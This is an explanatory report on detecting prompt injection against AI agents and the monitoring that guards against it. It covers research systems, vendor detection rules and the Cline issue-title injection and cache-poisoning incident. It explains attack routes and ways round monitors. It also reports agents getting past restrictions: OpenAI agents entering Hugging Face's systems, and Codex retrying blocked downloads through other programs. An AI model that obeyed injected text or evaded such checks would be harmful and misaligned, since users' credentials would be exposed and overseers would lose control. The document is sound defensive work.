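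GuardAgent first retrieves similar cases from its memory and gives them as examples to a language model, which writes a plan for the check. The model then turns the plan into code, which GuardAgent runs. The result is 0 if the action complies and 1 if it does not, with reasons. For example, if an administrator asks for a patient's laboratory results, the code compares the databases the agent would use with those open to administrators, finds that the laboratory database is not among them, and blocks the action. Running code makes the final comparison exact, but the model still has to translate the rule correctly.

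Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on 316 hospital requests from physicians, nurses and administrators, and on 200 web tasks governed by six rules, such as a ban on car rental without a driving licence. Its accuracy was above 98% on the hospital requests and above 83% on the web tasks. Both tests contain roughly equal numbers of permitted and forbidden actions. They show that GuardAgent can apply a known rule to a known user, but they don't measure whether it can detect injection.

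An attack that stays within the rules passes such a check. If an injected instruction makes a physician's agent fetch another patient's diagnosis, a rule based only on the physician's role allows it. Policies also fail when they grant too much. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a system that limits each permission to a stated purpose. When the policy granted only the permissions the tasks needed, none of 45 attacks succeeded and the system blocked no harmless cases. When the researchers also allowed one outside web address for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded, although the monitor was unchanged.

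### Two views of the same file

Text can lose its origin label in a file just as it can in an agent's memory. An agent may save a market news summary containing an attacker's sentence as report.md, then read it the next day as its own work. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this stored injection in *DualView*. It defeats earlier systems that keep untrusted text away from the main model but track it only within the agent's context.

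DualView keeps two versions of the data. In AgentView, symbols replace the untrusted text, and the agent can copy or move a symbol without reading what it stands for. HumanView contains the original text, which people and ordinary programs need. DualView sends each tool call to the appropriate version and keeps the two synchronised. If the agent writes a symbol into report.md, a user who opens the file sees the original text, while the agent still sees the symbol. The same method covers the shell, the network and messages to other agents. DualView runs as a plug-in for OpenClaw and does not require changes to the tools.

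Kim and colleagues report that DualView blocked every injection attack in their tests, including stored ones. To measure usefulness, they ran it on PinchBench, a benchmark of ordinary agent tasks, where it scored 82.1, close to the unprotected agent's score. DualView does not judge whether text is malicious, so attackers gain no advantage from new wording, but it also does not alert a security team to attempted attacks.

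This kind of design does not work well for tasks whose steps are in the untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the model choosing the actions would have to read that text to determine what to do, which would break the separation.

### "Do what this email asks"

Users often ask agents to follow instructions found in outside text. Costa and colleagues mention a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, where the agent has to read the list and then act on it. A user might also ask an agent to do what an email says. An alignment check finds no departure from the request when the agent follows the email, and a rule against obeying untrusted text makes the task impossible.

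*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives a harmful example in which a user asks the agent to open an email about a frozen account and follow the steps, adding that the security code is in a file named recovery_phrase.txt. The email is fake, and the phrase would give the attacker control of the user's cryptocurrency wallet. The user asked for the agent to read the file and enter the phrase on the website, so a detector would have to identify the website as fraudulent or use the fact that no honest service asks for a recovery phrase in this way.

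A request to follow someone else's instructions probably delegates only some decisions. A customer who tells an agent to follow a supplier's delivery instructions has probably let the supplier choose the date, but not a new bank account. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) similarly distinguishes material supplied for a task from authority to govern it. Even if a system instructs an agent to obey an authenticated permission checker, a document that merely claims to contain the checker's decision has no such authority. *DelegateGuard* notes that origin labels alone do not record who holds a delegated power, whether that person may pass it on, or whether someone has withdrawn it.

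Agents often give other people more authority than the user did. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added messages from the user's contacts to 618 simulated tasks. In one task, the user has chosen a new password and a friend writes to suggest a different one. The instructions contain enough information for the agent to refuse the suggestion. Among the strongest models, such messages caused agents to fail 55% of the tasks they had previously passed. This was the largest loss from any of the four hazards tested, which included planted injections. Nobody in the password example has to be an attacker, so a detector that looks for malice would miss the agent's mistake.

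Blocking all outside instructions also fails, because some legitimate tasks require the agent to follow them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice to log in before paying. In AgentDojo, by contrast, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, so a defence can score well by keeping the agent to its first plan. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o.

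| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard 2, a text filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard, a text filter | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent, which updates tool permissions | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT, which can revise its initial plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

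CaMeL's perfect security in this test is of little use because its agent completed no tasks. The test somewhat disadvantages the defences because the researchers told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which is one way to settle a doubtful case. But it also favours them by using a standard attack that was not adapted to each defence.

*ATrust* (2026) describes a more flexible system that can extend trust to more sources as a task proceeds. Attackers can target the decision to extend trust. In the *ATrust* tests, attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 50.2% of the time without a defence. An adaptive attack that included claims of its own trustworthiness succeeded against ATrust 12.1% of the time. This is much lower, but some false claims of authority still worked.

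Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no policy can entirely avoid confusing attacks with legitimate tasks. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have invented it. If the agent has the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It then refuses the honest refund with probability 1 − *p* and pays the attacker with probability *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever *p* is. For example, an agent that pays nine times in ten refuses 10% of honest refunds and pays 90% of fraudulent ones.

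A detector with the same information faces the same limit. To tell the cases apart, it needs a fact that differs between them, which it could get by looking up the approval in the company's expense system or asking the department head. The proof does not establish how often indistinguishable cases occur. That depends on what a particular system can verify, so a company with good approval records may have few of them.

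### Vague requests and missing history

Most users do not spell out the limits of a request. "Handle Maria's messages while I'm away" might cover moving a meeting, but probably not deleting a project. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle one person's requests without listing exceptions, and that person then asked for something the user had not meant to allow. With no earlier messages from that person, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After the agents had seen up to ten ordinary requests from the same person, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The agents still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests.

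These figures measure agents rather than detectors, but a detector that reads only the latest message lacks the same history. Reading more history also carries a risk, because an attacker can send several harmless requests first to make a later attack look normal.

Explicit limits from the user help when one message mixes permitted and forbidden requests. In another test, a colleague's email asked the agent to update an internal record and send a commitment to an outside company. The user had authorised only the internal work. GPT-5.2 contacted the outside company in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A detector could apply the same explicit limit when judging the agent's actions.

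### The privacy cost of context

Each of these checks works better with more information about the user. AlignmentCheck reads the full record of a session, which may include private conversations and the contents of files. GuardAgent also receives the full log, and the user profiles in its web test include age, vaccination status, membership and whether the person has a driving licence. A penetration tester's agreement or an employee's earlier requests may be just as sensitive. If a company collects all this in one place, an attacker who breaks into the detector gets much of the data it was meant to protect.

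Some checks can work with less private data. To apply a rule that hotel guests must be over 18, a detector needs only a yes or no, which a separate identity service could provide without revealing the guest's age. FIDES can compare labels without sending the text to another company's model. Judging whether an action fits a vague request is harder with so little data, because the useful evidence may be in a remark the user made a week earlier. A company therefore has to decide how much of its employees' work a detector may read, and accept more errors if it allows very little.

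## What can be seen while an agent is working?

The user's request helps a detector identify an attack only if the detector also has a record of what the agent did. In the ticket example, a full record would include the user's prompt, the ticket's text, the agent's written reasoning between steps, and each tool call with its result. It would also include the processes the agent started on the computer, the files they opened and the addresses they contacted. No single collection point supplies all of this.

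### Where to collect the record

A sensor on the machine records processes, file access and network connections. It works with any agent, and it can record what a script does even when the agent's own log shows only a single command. Its coverage depends on the operating system. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), a detection rule from a company that sells security software, looks for AI tools that open files such as password databases. In the January 2026 version, Elastic's sensor reported when a file was created on Linux but not when one was read, so the rule would have missed an agent reading a private key on a Linux laptop.

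A company that hosts an agent in the cloud can monitor the agent's environment. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes detectors that look for malicious programs, reverse shells and attack tools in this environment and report them in near real time.

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, records calls and their results, and can refuse a call. A company can cover many agents this way without installing software on every laptop. However, coding agents usually run shell commands and read local files directly, without going through the gateway. In the ticket case, a gateway might record the ticket's text but not the theft of the key. Cisco, which sells a security product for agents, says that ordinary gateways for web software also can't interpret a model's reasoning.

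A hook runs inside the agent's loop, for instance just before each tool call. It can compare the proposed call with the user's request and the conversation so far, and stop the call before it does harm. Uber uses one to block credentials. But if the call runs a script, the command passed to the hook doesn't show what the script will do. The hook also depends on the agent's settings, which an attacker may be able to change, as the malicious skills did when they installed their own hooks.

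| Collection point | What it records | Delay | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the machine | Processes, files and network connections; also prompts and reasoning if it reads the agent's session files | Very short for checks on the machine, minutes for searches of collected logs | Yes, if it can intercept the operation; a search of logs comes too late |
| Gateway | Tool calls and results that pass through it | Each call waits for the check | Yes, but only calls that pass through it |
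| Hook in the loop | Prompts, available reasoning, proposed tool calls and their results | Each step waits for the check | Yes, before the tool runs |

A block can also cover a whole tool server. Cisco's DefenseClaw, an open-source security program for agents such as OpenClaw, lets administrators block particular MCP servers. Cisco says a new block takes effect in two seconds (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

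Cisco's *Glossary* for DefenseClaw separates the severity of a finding from the action taken, which can be to allow, warn, block or quarantine. So a security team might only warn about a severe finding if the evidence for it is weak.

### Judging one event at a time

The simplest rules respond to a single event. Elastic's sensitive-file rule raises an alert when a process on its list of AI tools opens a file on its list of file names. The rule is fast and easy to check, but even small gaps in the lists can make it miss access to sensitive files. Its description mentions SSH private keys, yet the January 2026 query contained none of the usual names for them. The AI tool itself also has to open the file. If Cursor starts a separate program to print the file, the sensor records that program's name and the rule does not match.

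Broader rules produce more alerts than analysts can use. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* detects when someone starts an AI tool with its permission checks switched off. The alert is useful, but developers also switch these checks off to save time, and Elastic labels the rule as noisy.

### Comparing an event with a baseline

A detector can flag activity that departs from a baseline, which is a record of earlier behaviour. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* flags AI tools on Macs that contact an unfamiliar web domain. Another Elastic rule flags types of alert that appear today but did not appear in the previous five days. Neither rule requires a list of attackers' addresses, so both can flag an attack that nobody has described before.

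In the ticket case, the domain rule would probably flag the attacker's server. It would also flag an agent's first visit to a documentation site, and it would miss a theft through a service the agent uses every day.

Baselines work best when behaviour is repetitive, as on a server that runs the same few programs. A coding agent's work can vary more, since it may edit a web page in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon. Sysdig (2026), another security company, wrote in March that no established detection layer had a model of normal behaviour for coding agents. A company can build one from its own records, but any attack that happens while it collects them becomes part of the baseline.

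### Asking a language model

A language model can classify events that are hard to describe in a fixed rule. Elastic's *LLM-Based Curl Activity Triage* applies one to curl, a common command-line program for web requests. According to detection.fyi, a catalogue of detection rules, the rule first excludes approved destinations, then removes sensitive values from the remaining commands and groups them by computer and destination. The model then classifies the activity as malicious, harmless or suspicious, meaning that it needs investigation. The rule raises an alert only if the model classifies the activity as malicious or suspicious and gives a confidence score above 0.7.

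This model reads the commands but not the user's request. AlignmentCheck, a guardrail from Meta, has access to the request but must read the whole session to use it.

Elastic recommends using a model only for questions that a query cannot answer. A model is slower than a query, uses tokens, and may give different answers from one run to the next, which a query does not. Injected text can also mislead the model, as it can mislead one that inspects skills.

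### A sequence rule for the ticket

Reading a private key is common on a developer's machine, and so is contacting a new address. A sequence rule responds only when such events occur in a particular order. For the ticket example, a simple version could keep track of three states:

```
start   -> exposed   agent reads text from outside the company
exposed -> holding   agent, or a program it started, reads a private key
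holding -> ALERT     request to an unapproved address within four steps
holding -> exposed   four steps pass without such a request
```

The following table applies the rule to two invented sessions, both of which begin with a request to summarise a ticket.

| Step | Harmless session | State | Malicious session | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the ticket | exposed | Fetches the ticket | exposed |
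| 2 | Opens an outside web page linked in it | exposed | Lists the user's home folder | exposed |
| 3 | Fetches a related ticket | exposed | Reads the SSH key | holding |
| 4 | Writes the summary | exposed | Sends a request to an unapproved address | ALERT |

The harmless agent also contacts an outside address, but it has not read a key, so the rule does not trigger. The rule can stop the malicious request at step 4 if it runs in a hook, but if it runs on stored logs, the alert comes after the agent has sent the key.

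The rule still misses some attacks and raises some false alarms. Suppose the user asks the agent to set up a new server by following instructions in a supplier's ticket. The agent reads the ticket, reads the key and connects to the server, and the rule raises a false alarm. Adding the user's request as a condition would prevent this, but the detector would have to collect more information.

An attacker could also have the agent take five harmless steps between reading the key and sending it. A longer window would catch this but would also link more unrelated events. If the attacker is the customer who opened the ticket, the agent could post the key as a reply, and the rule would not match because Jira is an approved address.

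### Project Quarry

Cisco released Project Quarry in late October 2026. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across sequences of harmless actions. In one example from Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, Quarry raises an alert if an agent reads secrets and then makes an outside request within four steps. This closely resembles the ticket rule.

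Quarry works on the ordered history of a session, including messages, tool calls, their results and MCP traffic. When it loads a rule, it checks the rule's syntax and logic and compiles the rule into a finite automaton, a set of states and transitions like the one above. A faulty rule therefore stops the program before it processes any session.

The conditions in a rule can be exact or learned. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*, ordinary checks cover commands, matching text and the order of operations, while classifiers and language models assess suspicious instructions. A rule might raise an alert only if a classifier flagged the ticket's text before the agent read a key. This would reduce false alarms, but the rule would miss an attack if new wording got past the classifier. The four-step rule avoids this weakness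 because it doesn't depend on how the attacker phrased the instruction.

When a rule matches, Quarry returns the operations and pieces of text that caused the match, so an analyst can check them. It can analyze saved logs or a running agent, but other software has to do any blocking. Cisco uses it in its commercial product, AI Defense. The developers advise reviewing any rule written by a model before using it to block anything.

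The evidence that Quarry detects real attacks is thin so far. Cisco's main illustration is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got around internet restrictions during a test, found exposed credentials and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which looked ordinary. Cisco's researchers used the published timeline to work out where rules might have matched, but Antipov reports that they had not run Quarry on the actual logs.

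That exercise suggests that the rule language can describe an attack of this kind. But a matching rule is much easier to write once the attack is known, and one incident's timeline is not enough to calculate a false-positive rate. Measuring that rate would require running the same rules on many ordinary sessions. Users can test rules on their own records before switching them on, which is probably the most useful check for any one company.

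### Alerts from programs that an AI tool started

A security team can also use the agent as a reason to take existing alerts more seriously. Elastic (2026) publishes a rule that escalates alerts from its endpoint software when the program involved descends from an AI coding tool. The query works in four steps:

1. It finds processes whose parent has a name such as "claude", "cursor" or "codex". For OpenClaw, which runs inside a general-purpose program, it looks for the agent's name in the parent's command line.
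2. It searches the ancestry of each alerted process for one of those parents. This covers a script started by a shell that the agent started.
3. It discards nine kinds of alert.
4. It groups the remaining alerts by computer and AI tool, and escalates a group if it contains at least two different detections.

Elastic gives the result a risk score of 99 and the severity "critical". Elastic's first version, from February 2026, was much looser. It escalated any single alert below an AI tool, except for four kinds of alert. The November version is less likely to interrupt an analyst over one odd command during a software build.

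The change could make the rule miss the attack in the ticket case. Two of the excluded alerts cover credential access by an AI tool or its descendants, perhaps excluded because they already name the tool. If the endpoint software flags the key theft with one of these alerts and the upload with a separate one, only the upload counts, and the rule does not escalate. The rule also searches only the previous nine minutes, so it would not combine two detections ten minutes apart.

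Even when the rule works as intended, it shows only that something suspicious happened below an AI tool in the process tree. Elastic tells analysts to check recently installed extensions and skills next, and to search the conversation history for signs of injection.

### Estimating what will happen next

All the methods so far respond only after a suspicious event. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that estimates the chance of a violation before one occurs. The paper's example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

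ProbGuard reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The monitor learns from recorded runs how often one state follows another. If *n*ᵢ is the number of recorded steps out of state *i*, *n*ᵢⱼ the number that led to state *j*, and *k*ᵢ the number of states that could possibly follow *i*, then the estimated probability of moving from *i* to *j* is

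*P*(*j* | *i*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

The added 1 keeps a possible but unrecorded step from getting a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

Let *r*(*i*) be the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from state *i*. It is 1 in the unsafe state itself and 0 where no violation can follow. For every other state,

*r*(*i*) = Σⱼ *P*(*j* | *i*) *r*(*j*)

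The probability of staying safe is 1 − *r*(*i*). ProbGuard intervenes when this falls below a threshold, θ. For example, if the robot is about to leave with the stove on, the probability of staying safe might be 0.86. With θ set at 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent can turn off the stove before it goes. ProbGuard can also stop the run.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and 30 recorded runs per task.

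| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented almost all unsafe outcomes, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten. The warning looks like the better compromise, but it works only if the agent acts on it, and an agent that is following an attacker's instructions might not.

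The second test used a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. ProbGuard predicted every violation in the seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation. But in two other scenarios at that threshold, the warning came only 0.34 and 0.01 seconds before, too late to be much use. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

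The calculation is fast enough to run inside an agent's loop. It took about 430 milliseconds per decision, and under 50 when the researchers computed the probabilities for each state in advance. Collecting enough recorded runs is a bigger difficulty. The researchers used 30 runs for the household tasks, but a formal guarantee on the probabilities would have required between 530 and about 100,000.

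None of these tests involved an attacker, and it isn't clear how well the method would transfer to attacks. For the ticket example, the states could record whether the agent has read outside text, read a key and contacted an unapproved address. The learned probabilities would then depend on how many attacks the recorded runs contained. An injected instruction can also push the agent along a path it rarely took before. Because the model's estimate depends only on the recorded states, it would give the server setup and the theft the same risk unless those states included the user's request.

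### Ordinary agents that resemble intruders

Most companies use endpoint rules that were written when certain actions nearly always pointed to an intruder. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of alerts from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56% of the blocks on activity started by AI agents, counted per machine, and rules about running suspicious code accounted for 29%. These are shares of the blocks, so they do not give the false-positive rate.

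Many of the blocks came from a browser-automation skill that Claude Code was using. The skill used PowerShell, the Windows command language, to decrypt the browser's stored credentials, and attackers use the same standard method to steal them. Sophos considers the skill's activity almost certainly harmless but says the rule was right to block it.

In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from Python's official website using certutil, a Windows certificate program that intruders often misuse for downloads. When Sophos blocked that, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another Windows program, which Sophos also blocked. Analysts used to treat this kind of persistence as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple malicious script would have stopped.

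A security team can exempt familiar agent behaviour from its rules, as Sophos had already done by narrowing one old PowerShell rule. But exemptions can also hide an attack, because an injected agent runs under the same name as a harmless one and may use the same commands. Sophos therefore recommends keeping some rules in force regardless of who started the activity. In one session, Claude closed the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored data and listed the credentials saved in Windows. These actions deserve an analyst's attention even if the developer asked for them.

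### Different runs and unreliable explanations

An agent can respond differently to the same request, so a single clean run is weak evidence. If an injected instruction succeeds in 20% of runs, the chance that five independent test runs all look harmless is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This problem affects both baselines and sandbox tests of a new skill. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues averaged their ProbGuard results over repeated runs, but they still warn that the risk estimates may be unreliable for states the agent rarely entered.

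The agent's stated reasoning is more text from the same model, and it isn't guaranteed to reveal why the agent read the key. An agent could write that it is "checking the connection settings" when the real cause was a sentence in the ticket. The injected text might even supply that explanation. If the agent writes openly that it is following an instruction in the ticket to send the key, the detector has a strong lead. An innocent explanation is much weaker evidence, because it would look the same whether or not the ticket caused the action.

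Repeating the run tests the cause more directly. An investigator could run the agent ten times in a safe copy of the environment with the ticket's suspicious paragraph, and ten times without it. If the agent reads the key in eight of the first ten runs and none of the other ten, the paragraph is very probably the cause, whatever the agent wrote. Repeating runs takes far too long to block an attack live, but it is useful in an investigation.

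### Alerts that come too late

Agents act quickly. The first two download attempts that Sophos recorded from Codex were one second apart. Elastic's escalation rule runs every five minutes, so an agent could read a key and send it out well before the next search. After the alert, the company could still replace the key and look for other affected computers, but it could not undo the theft of a customer list or a contract.

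To prevent the leak, a check has to run before the request leaves, in a hook or in a sensor that can intercept it. That leaves little time for careful review. A fast sequence rule can hold the few requests that follow access to a secret, so that a language model or a person can examine them while the agent waits. The block has to cover the destination or the data as well as the program, because an agent that cannot send a file with one program may try another, as Codex did.

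## What do records of past attacks contribute?

Many detection rules begin as descriptions of earlier attacks. An attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, is documented well enough to trace that process from the first report to the narrowing of a rule seven months later.

### The attack on Cline

In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent to sort the issues, or problem reports, that people file on GitHub, which hosts Cline's code. The agent used Claude and ran in GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for software projects. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user a shell.

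The sorting job had few permissions, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then plant altered ones. The nightly job would load these and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens used to release software under Cline's name.

In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes finding this flaw and reporting it privately on 1 January. He tried to reach the company three more times but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also replaced its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the token Cline had failed to delete to publish a version of its command-line tool that also installed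 OpenClaw. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the rest of the package was unchanged. The version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

### Rebuilding the attack from logs

Cline's account explains how the unauthorised version was released, but not when someone stole the token. To find out, Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched GH Archive, a public copy of activity on GitHub. On 28 January, an account with a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation opened an issue with injected instructions in the title. Within about five minutes, the issue was closed and retitled "user error". It has since disappeared from GitHub, but Bargury recovered the original title from the archive. The wording closely followed tests that Khan had run in a public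 copy of Cline's project, so the attacker had probably been watching Khan's work.

Several nightly jobs also failed between 31 January and 3 February, at a cleanup step that produced no output. Khan recognised this as a sign of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had published. On 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working tokens. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the tokens.

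This evidence is strong, but the link between the issue and the stolen token is still an inference. The archive contains the issue's title but not the agent's session, so it doesn't show whether the agent obeyed. It probably did, since the agent ran Khan's planted code every time he tested it in the copy.

### What an attacker can change cheaply

Bargury lists the attacker's account name, email address and domains, the ID of a malicious code change, and several deleted scripts. Other companies can search their logs for these indicators immediately. A match would be strong evidence, but the attacker can replace all of these indicators in an afternoon.

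In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker, and he called the ranking the pyramid of pain. The table applies a condensed version to the Cline attack.

| Level | Example from the attack | What the attacker must do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and similar IDs | The ID of the malicious code change | Edit one character |
| Addresses and domains | The address that received callbacks | Register another |
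| Traces left on a system | The cleanup step that failed without output | Work out what gave the attack away and fix it |
| Tools | The software for poisoning the cache | Modify the tool or write a new one |
| Way of operating | Outside text steers an agent with a shell, which plants files that a release job trusts | Find another route to the tokens |

The wording of an injected instruction belongs near the bottom of the pyramid because attackers can easily rephrase it. The attacker's title and the example Khan later published give the agent nearly the same instruction, but they start with different words and name different packages. A rule that matched the opening words or package name of one title would miss the other. Coding agents have probably made new tools easier to build too, which leaves the attacker's way of operating as the most durable thing to detect.

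Even then, it matters which part of the attack a rule describes. In May 2026 an attacker used the same cache route against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, the attacker got in through a pull request, a proposed change to the code, so a rule about text in an agent's prompt would have missed the attack. A rule about untrusted jobs writing to a cache that a release job uses could have caught both this attack and the earlier one.

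MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, compares incidents to look for steps they share. It mapped attacks involving OpenClaw onto a common list of techniques and identified the "chokepoint techniques" that attackers depended on.

### A rule, its tests and its retirement

sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* cites the Cline attack as its real-world example. The rule checks the settings of GitHub Actions jobs without running them. It finds steps that start a known AI agent, reads the fields that make up the agent's prompt, and raises an alert if they include text that outsiders control, such as an issue title or branch name. An issue number doesn't trigger it, because GitHub assigns the number.

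The rule would have flagged Cline's job before anyone attacked it. However, the rule's documentation recommends a fix that satisfies the rule without removing the danger. It tells developers to put the title in an environment variable, a named value outside the prompt, and tell the agent where to find it. The agent then still reads the title and may obey instructions in it. Removing the agent's shell access is safer, and Cline has said that any future automation of this kind will not have it.

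The rule also covers only the agents on its list. According to SecurityV0 (2026), researchers showed in April 2026 that text in issues and pull requests could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub when they ran in GitHub Actions. The rule's documentation names three agents, and Google's is not one of them.

A regression test checks that a later change hasn't brought back an old fault. The documentation already provides suitable cases for testing the rule, which should flag a prompt that contains the issue title and ignore one that contains only the issue number. To test the agent itself, a developer could open an issue in an isolated copy of the project, whose title tells the agent to create an empty file, and check whether the file appears. The developer should repeat this several times because agents' responses vary. MITRE is developing code to replay attacks in this way,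 starting with prompt injection against companies' chatbots.

Rules also need removing, or at least narrowing, when the flaw they describe is gone. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that jobs outsiders can start may no longer write to the main branch's cache, a change that closed the route used against Cline. In August, GitHub (2026) narrowed three cache-poisoning rules in CodeQL, its code-checking program, so that they report only jobs that can still write there. GitHub (2025) also removed three rules from its standard sets in February 2025 because they produced no relevant alerts, and automatically closed their existing alerts.

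A company that runs GitHub on its own servers may not have the new cache restriction, as trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out. If it installs the narrower rules before it has that restriction, it could lose a warning it still needs. The rule about prompts remains useful everywhere, because a read-only cache doesn't stop an agent from following instructions in an issue title. Cline's sorting job also held a key to its Anthropic account, which an attacker could have stolen without touching the cache.

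### Where the records are

A security team can look for past attacks in several places. Each is good for a different purpose.

| Source | What it contains | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records | Affected products and versions, and the fix | Finding and replacing installed copies |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, case studies and countermeasures for AI systems | Comparing attacks and finding techniques that no rule covers |
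| OWASP's list for agentic applications | Ten broad risks, such as goal hijacking and tool misuse | Planning a security review |
| Public AI incident databases | What happened, who was harmed and links to reports | Finding precedents |
| An organisation's own logs | Prompts, tool calls and system events | Reconstructing an attack and writing precise rules |

For the Cline attack, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) identifies the bad and corrected versions. It rates the severity as low, assigns no weakness class, and mentions neither the agent nor prompt injection. A Cline user can act on this record, but a company with a similar issue-sorting agent would not learn from it that its own agent is at risk. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) rates the same release as critical, so anyone who sorts alerts by severity would treat the attack very differently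 depending on which database they use.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the injection and the poisoned cache, and links to five reports. But the database selects "similar incidents" by comparing text. For this attack, it lists a copyright dispute over GitHub Copilot, biased images from DALL-E Mini and climate misinformation on YouTube, none of which would help a defender.

MITRE ATLAS is better suited to finding related attacks, because it organises them by technique. It also grades the evidence for each technique: "feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research setting. The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025, while EC-Council, a training organisation, gives a later total of 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The study of OpenClaw alone led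 MITRE to seven new techniques.

### Matching actions against a library of attacks

*ALRPHFS* (Xiang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) uses a language model to reduce past failures to short general descriptions, then compares an agent's behaviour with them. This avoids the slow work of writing a separate rule for every incident. The method starts with R-Judge, a collection of 569 agent sessions labelled safe or unsafe. In one example, an email asks an agent to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent does so. The resulting description is "Following third-party injected instructions to perform unauthorized access."

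Many sessions produce nearly the same pattern, so ALRPHFS removes duplicates. It converts each pattern into a vector, a list of numbers, so that patterns with similar meanings lie close together, and groups neighbouring vectors. It then selects the most central pattern and repeatedly adds the pattern farthest from those already selected, to cover the different kinds of risk.

To improve its pattern library, ALRPHFS has one model write variations on known attacks, which the detector tries to catch. After each miss, ALRPHFS revises the patterns and tests them on old and new attacks, restoring the previous version if the revision fails. The tests also include harmless sessions that resemble attacks. In one, the detector flagged an agent that had read a malicious email and only warned its user about it. The revised pattern therefore covers agents that follow the instructions in such an email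 and excludes those that only report them.

When an agent is running, a model summarises each request or proposed action in the same general terms. ALRPHFS then scores its similarity to the stored patterns:

*s* = α*b* + (1 − α)*d*

Here *b* measures shared keywords, *d* measures how close the vectors are, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. A score above a fixed threshold blocks the action immediately. Otherwise a language model reviews the case more slowly, blocking clear harm and allowing what is clearly safe. If the case is still unclear, a reversible action can go ahead under monitoring, but an irreversible one, such as running outside code, has to wait for more checks.

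In another example, an agent is about to withdraw $25,000 from a client's account because its memory contains a similar earlier workflow. The closest stored pattern describes blindly obeying unauthenticated instructions, and its score is only 0.61. The slower reasoning classifies the withdrawal as harmful.

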